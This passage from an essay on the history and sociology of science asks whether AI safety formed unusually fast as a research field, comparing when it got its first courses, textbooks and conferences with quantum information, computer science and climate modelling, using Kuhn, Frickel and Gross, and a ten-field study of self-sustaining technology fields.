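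The loose count mostly changes the order of the older fields. Quantum information moves ahead of computer science on courses and conferences because of Fredkin's class and the Endicott House meeting. AI safety stays last on both, except that it ties with climate modelling on conferences when measured from the late start, because the Puerto Rico meeting and the Princeton conference each took place a year before their field's late start.

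Counted from the late start, AI safety and quantum information differ by two years in how long they took to get a first textbook, and AI safety and computer science differ by 11 years in how long they took to hold a first conference. The two-year difference is within the error of the dates, but the 11-year difference is too large for that error to explain.

### The argument that AI safety formed unusually fast

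The case for calling AI safety fast begins with its recent growth. According to *Whose Safety?*, its share of accepted papers rose about 13-fold between 2020 and 2025, while the share for AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7%. Someone who watched this happen, and saw the first textbook and the first recurring conference arrive within two years of each other, could easily conclude that the field formed unusually fast. That conclusion needs four premises:

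- A first course, textbook or conference in AI safety is the same sort of event as in an older field.
- The start years mark the same stage in each field.
- A field that has reached these milestones has matured.
- The older fields show how long fields usually take.

AI safety is rarely ahead in the table, which already counts against the argument. But a false premise could make AI safety look slower than it was, so for each premise it matters whether the error does that or makes AI safety look faster.

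### Are the milestones comparable?

The first courses are the least comparable of these milestones. Stanford's seminar was a series of guest talks, while Preskill taught his subject from the beginning, so the strict count favours AI safety by including the seminar. If the count starts with the regular alignment courses of 2023 instead, AI safety no longer ranks ahead of quantum information on any milestone.

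AI safety's textbook was slow to appear even though the field had some advantages. Hendrycks could put his textbook online for free, whereas Wilkes and his colleagues needed a publisher, and donors paid for the AI safety courses that volunteers and charities ran. These advantages would be a good reason to discount a fast result, but correcting for them would only make the textbook look slower. Quantum information also had some of the same help, because Preskill's notes went online in the 1990s.

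The effect of money is harder to judge, because the older fields had patrons too. The US defence research agency funded Fredkin's group, and Shor's algorithm brought heavy government funding. The best evidence on whether money is enough comes from *Investigating how technology-focused academic fields become self-sustaining* (2021). Snodin and Kinniment traced ten fields that each aim to build a technology, including fusion power, RNA vaccines and quantum computing. They called a field self-sustaining if it could attract money and expertise without relying on a particular small group of people or funders. They marked 29 factors that might help a field grow as on or off for every year, mostly from 1920 to 2020.

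One factor was funding of more than \$1 million a year (in 1990 dollars) from funders who accept a fair chance of failure. All eight fields that became self-sustaining had this funding first, but some then took more than ten years to get there. The two fields that never became self-sustaining had also had it for a decade or more. On this evidence, a field probably needs such funding to become self-sustaining, but the funding alone doesn't make that happen quickly.

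Philanthropists have sometimes seen quick results, though. Muehlhauser estimates that \$10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s helped to transform medical ethics. He also describes law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules and began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. The John M. Olin Foundation started funding programmes at elite law schools in the early 1980s, and eight more universities gained them between 1986 and 1989. Donors could move that quickly because scholars had already spent about three decades developing the ideas. AI safety also had donors early, but it had far less established work for them to spread.

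Machine learning was already a large subject with its own departments and conferences, which probably sped up the first AI safety course but delayed the first standalone conference. A computer science department could give credit for a course on AI safety, and a conference such as ICML could host a workshop. Researchers therefore had less reason to start their own conference, and the 25 years before IASEAI partly reflect this lack of need.

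One reply is that every field in the table grew out of older ones. Quantum information came from physics and theoretical computer science, and computer science came from mathematics and electrical engineering. But climate modelling depended on meteorology more than the others depended on their older fields, and it went 36 years without a textbook. If such dependence delays a field's own institutions, climate modelling is the closest match to AI safety among the three. AI safety got its first textbook 12 years faster than climate modelling counting from the early start date, and 22 years faster counting from the late one. This is the most favourable comparison for AI safety, but it uses only one milestone in one field.

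### Do the start years match?

Several recent papers support 2016 as the late start year for AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's philosophical worries and says "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" turned them into a technical research agenda. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, finds increasing growth in publications since 2016. It attributes this partly to the spread of deep learning, which would have brought in researchers even without a good list of problems. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formalisation of both AI safety and AI ethics to the mid-2010s, when companies and others were starting to use AI systems.

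Quantum information's late start is different because it followed a specific breakthrough. Snodin and Kinniment judge that quantum computing was not self-sustaining in 1993, the year before Shor's algorithm, but was by 1996. *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining* explains that they chose 1996 because the US government had by then seen what the algorithm meant for security and announced its interest. They also say that quantum computing was the only one of their ten fields in which a theoretical result dramatically changed how important people thought the technology was. Hardly any field has a breakthrough like Shor's algorithm, so a late start year for another field will usually mark a slower and less distinct change.

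The answer depends heavily on the start year chosen for AI safety, as the next table shows. All the AI safety lags in the table use the strict dates of 2018, 2024 and 2025.

| Counting from | Course | Textbook | Conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965, Good's essay on the intelligence explosion | 53 | 59 | 60 |
| 2000, founding of the Singularity Institute | 18 | 24 | 25 |
| 2013, the institute makes technical research its main focus | 5 | 11 | 12 |
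| 2014, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | 4 | 10 | 11 |
| 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| 2023, attention after ChatGPT | −5 | 1 | 2 |
| *Quantum information, from 1981* | 16 | 19 | 17 |
| *Quantum information, from 1994* | 3 | 6 | 4 |

Counted from 2013, AI safety reached all three milestones in less time than quantum information did from its early start. Someone who thinks the institute did no real research before 2013 can therefore argue that AI safety was fast. Moving quantum information's early start to 1985, when Deutsch described a general quantum computer, makes the times to a first conference nearly equal, at 13 years for quantum information and 12 for AI safety. AI safety is still faster on the other two milestones.

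The argument for dating AI safety from 2000 is that fields usually have little activity in their first years, as quantum information did before Shor's algorithm. Snodin and Kinniment date a field's origin to the year people first deliberately explored the technology, however few they were. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) probably meets that test for AI safety. Starting AI safety in 2013 would leave out its early years of little activity while counting those of quantum information.

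The year 2023 is a better match for 1994 in one respect, because researchers arrived in large numbers that year. Counting from 2023 makes AI safety faster than quantum information on all three milestones, and faster than computer science on courses and textbooks. But a textbook published one year after the influx mostly shows that people had been preparing before it. Hendrycks's online course, for example, came out before ChatGPT. Counting from 2023 includes the results of that earlier work but leaves out the time it took.

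Choosing start years to suit the milestones is also a risk. In the ten-field study, the same person recorded a field's factors and decided when it had become self-sustaining. *Documents and Data Collection Process*, a guide to that study, says that dating a field's origin and establishment needed "the most subjective judgement". When the researchers tested how well the number of active factors predicted the year of establishment, the fit spiked at exactly zero years' difference. Snodin found this suspicious, although real turning points such as Shor's algorithm could produce the same spike. Choosing 2016 as the start year for AI safety carries the same risk, because anyone who knows that the first workshop came in 2016 and the first course in 2018 may find a nearby start year natural.

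### Does a milestone mean that a field has matured?

The idea that a textbook marks maturity owes a lot to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he defined normal science as research "firmly based upon one or more past scientific achievements" that a community accepts, for a time, as the foundation for its work. Textbooks pass on these achievements by setting out the accepted theory, showing many of its successful applications, and comparing those with observations and experiments. Kuhn called such an achievement a paradigm. Before a science has one, rival schools argue about the basics, as students of light did before Newton, and each writer has to start again from the foundations.

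If Kuhn is right, a field's first textbook appears after its researchers have stopped arguing about foundations. This fits quantum information well, since researchers agreed on what a quantum computer was before Nielsen and Chuang's book came out. In climate modelling, researchers seem to have agreed on the foundations long before the first textbook, so a late textbook doesn't necessarily mean that a field matured late.

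AI safety fits Kuhn's account badly. Everitt and colleagues compared nine research agendas in 2018 and found that they overlapped only in part. Just one covered the consequences for society, and in another, from Berkeley, the connection to AGI had "all but vanished". They thought that even finding the right way to picture a future AGI was a major challenge. Many of the agendas assumed an agent that plans towards a goal, but Eric Drexler told Everitt and colleagues that AI could become superhuman through increasingly automated research and development, without any such agent. Hendrycks's textbook did not appear until 2024, and LaCroix's, published in 2025, started from a different definition of the problem.

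More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) catalogues 195 benchmarks, or standard tests, for AI safety and places only seven in its most popular tier. The code repositories for 137 had gone stale. More than a third circulated only as preprints, including AdvBench, which has over 2,600 citations. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of basic research standards, such as sharing results publicly and making claims checkable, because so much of the field relies on trust and reputation. A field whose researchers are still proposing such rules isn't yet practising normal science in Kuhn's sense.

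Kuhn also warned against reading too much into textbooks. In *A Role for History*, the introduction to the same book, he wrote that textbooks aim to persuade and teach, and compared their picture of science to a tourist brochure's picture of a country. Wray (2024), in *“Textbook Science” before and after Structure*, finds two views in Kuhn, that textbooks misleadingly tidy up the past and that they drive normal science. For the second, Wray draws on Ludwik Fleck, who wrote earlier about how scientists come to think alike and described how textbooks stabilise a scientific community.

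A textbook written before a field reaches agreement may help to bring it about. Baker's history of medical ethics, which Muehlhauser finds compelling, gives an example from bioethics. Publishers had no market for medical ethics textbooks while American medical schools did not require courses in the subject, and they produced none. By 1984, 84% of schools required a course in medical ethics or bioethics. Instructors needed a book, and they found *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. A generation of medical students then learned to argue from its four principles of autonomy, justice, doing good and avoiding harm. The book's success owed a lot to being available when schools started to require the subject, so its publication did not show that doctors already agreed with it.

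A textbook written before a field agrees on its foundations shows that somebody with time and support has tried to define the field, and the attempt may fail. Several people have tried this for AI safety, with rather different books, and no university requirement has yet made one of them the standard. AI safety therefore took 24 years to get a first serious attempt, Hendrycks's book, while quantum information took 19 years to get a book with agreed foundations, Nielsen and Chuang's. AI safety will take longer than 24 years to get an equivalent of Nielsen and Chuang's book, if it ever gets one.

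Sociologists explain the other milestones differently. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, treat a new way of doing research as something like a social movement. Its members have a shared programme and organise to promote it, and other researchers resist because success would change who gets attention, jobs and money. Frickel and Gross offer four propositions about when such a movement does well:

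- It is more likely to appear when high-status people are unhappy with the dominant ideas of the day.
- It is more likely to succeed when it can get money, jobs, equipment and prestige.
- It also does better when it has places where members can spend sustained time with potential recruits.
- Its success depends on presenting its ideas in a way that resonates with people already in the field.

Frickel and Gross illustrated these propositions with successful and unsuccessful movements, but offered the propositions as a starting point, not tested results. Courses and summer schools are the kind of place the third proposition describes. On this theory, a course helps a field grow, and its date shows when the organisers got to work. The fourth proposition fits "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which restated a philosopher's worries as tasks for machine-learning researchers.

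The theory applies much less well to climate modelling. Meteorologists had little reason to resist a better way of doing what they already did, so nobody needed a separate course to win recruits. The same milestone therefore helps persuade people in AI safety but is mostly a convenience in climate modelling, and comparing the dates can't show which field matured faster.

The ten-field study also supports this doubt. Snodin and Kinniment gave a reason for each of their eight establishment years, and none of the reasons is a course or a textbook. They chose 1956 for AI because a summer workshop at Dartmouth College settled the field's main aims that year, 2013 for lab-grown meat because of a public tasting of a burger, and 2000 for genetic circuits because two papers appeared in the same issue of *Nature*. In quantum computing, all three strict milestones came one to four years after their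 establishment year of 1996, whereas in AI safety at least the first course came before the field was mature.

### Do the older fields show what is normal?

Quantum information, computer science and climate modelling all succeeded. Fields that died out after ten years are unlikely to be chosen for comparison, because hardly anyone remembers them. The comparison therefore makes fields in general look faster than they are, which is the best reason to think that the table understates AI safety's relative speed.

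The ten-field study can be used to estimate the size of the error. The eight fields that became self-sustaining took 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years from their origin, with a median of 18 years and a mean of 23.5. The other two, atomically precise manufacturing and a programme to reverse ageing, were still not self-sustaining after 31 and 40 years.

Leaving those two out makes the average too short, and giving them a lag of 31 or 40 would be wrong as well, because they are still waiting. Snodin used a method from medical statistics called the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which handles patients who leave a study before anyone knows what happens to them. The share of fields still waiting after $t$ years is

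$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

where $d_i$ fields became self-sustaining after $t_i$ years and $n_i$ were still waiting just before that. With ten fields the share falls to 0.9 after five years, 0.7 after 16, 0.6 after 17, 0.5 after 19 and 0.3 after 26. It then stays at 0.3 until lab-grown meat succeeds after 63 years. The area under this curve is the mean wait, which is 31 years instead of 23.5. Even this is probably too low, because the curve reaches zero only on the assumption that the two stragglers would have succeeded by then.

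If AI safety became self-sustaining when its papers multiplied in 2023–24, it took 23 or 24 years from 2000. Five of the eight successful fields were faster and three were slower, so its pace was ordinary. But its new journal and many of its courses still depend on a few donors, so one could argue that it isn't self-sustaining yet, after 26 years. Snodin and Kinniment might not have included AI safety in their list. They dropped reusable spaceflight after collecting data on it, because most of the work took place outside universities, which was also true of early AI safety.

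Muehlhauser's case studies include two fields that stayed small and resemble early AI safety in some ways. Cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, began in the 1960s, but companies had preserved only about 250 people by 2015. Molecular nanotechnology has had steady advocates since the mid-1980s but has received little scientific attention. Advocates of both went to the public before doing much technical work and were dismissive of scientists in neighbouring fields. Cryobiologists and chemists then shut them out. Muehlhauser stresses that these are rough impressions, and that the fields may have stalled simply because their central claims were doubtful.

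The Singularity Institute also put outreach before technical research, and it could have gone the same way. Only two factors separated the two stragglers in the ten-field study from all eight successes. The stragglers faced mainstream opposition and had no early prototype. This is weak evidence, because there were only two failures, and both were chosen partly because the study's researchers moved in circles that talked about them. But it suggests that AI safety did well to reach its milestones at all.

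Three comparison fields are also far too few to show whether AI safety was unusually fast. If all four fields were equally likely to be the fastest, AI safety would come first a quarter of the time by chance. Coming first on all three of courses, textbooks and conferences would be only slightly better evidence, because a field that is quick to get one is usually quick to get the others. For the chance of coming first to fall to one in 20, the comparison would need 19 other fields. On the strict count of textbooks, the only milestone with a date for every field, AI safety came third of four.

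Better samples exist for questions other than speed. In *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, Krauss (2025) traced how more than 350 major fields started, but not how soon they got courses and textbooks. He found that each began with a new method or tool, and that large teams and more funding were not common to all of them. About a quarter of the fields, including computer science, are themselves the new method. His sample again includes only fields that survived, so it can't show how often a new tool fails to produce a field.

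In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser (2014) asked the sociologist what research was still missing. Frickel said that researchers learn relatively little from case studies about the broader conditions in which movements succeed, and that he wanted explicitly comparative work. He suspected that new fields come in waves, with one in the 1930s that included criminology and another in the 1970s that included women's studies, but he hadn't yet found a systematic way to identify such movements across disciplines. If he is right about waves, when a field starts affects how quickly it grows, and a field from 2000 should be compared with others from about the same time. The three fields compared with AI safety here are all at least 19 years older.

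### What each comparison implies for AI safety

People who have compared young fields draw different lessons. Muehlhauser is optimistic about the usual ways of funding a field. Snodin thought his data pointed slightly away from any single decisive step, because fields became self-sustaining after many factors had accumulated. Frickel thinks ideas win when their supporters build networks and alliances, and Krauss thinks the way to speed up science is to develop new tools deliberately.

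AI safety's history gives some support to both Frickel and Krauss. Frickel's view fits the growth of structured courses, which deliberately recruited people from 2021 onwards. Krauss's view fits the tripling of AI safety papers between 2023 and 2024, because by then anyone could run experiments on a capable language model. But people who took the courses in 2021 and 2022 would also have started publishing around then, so we can't tell the two explanations apart from the dates alone.
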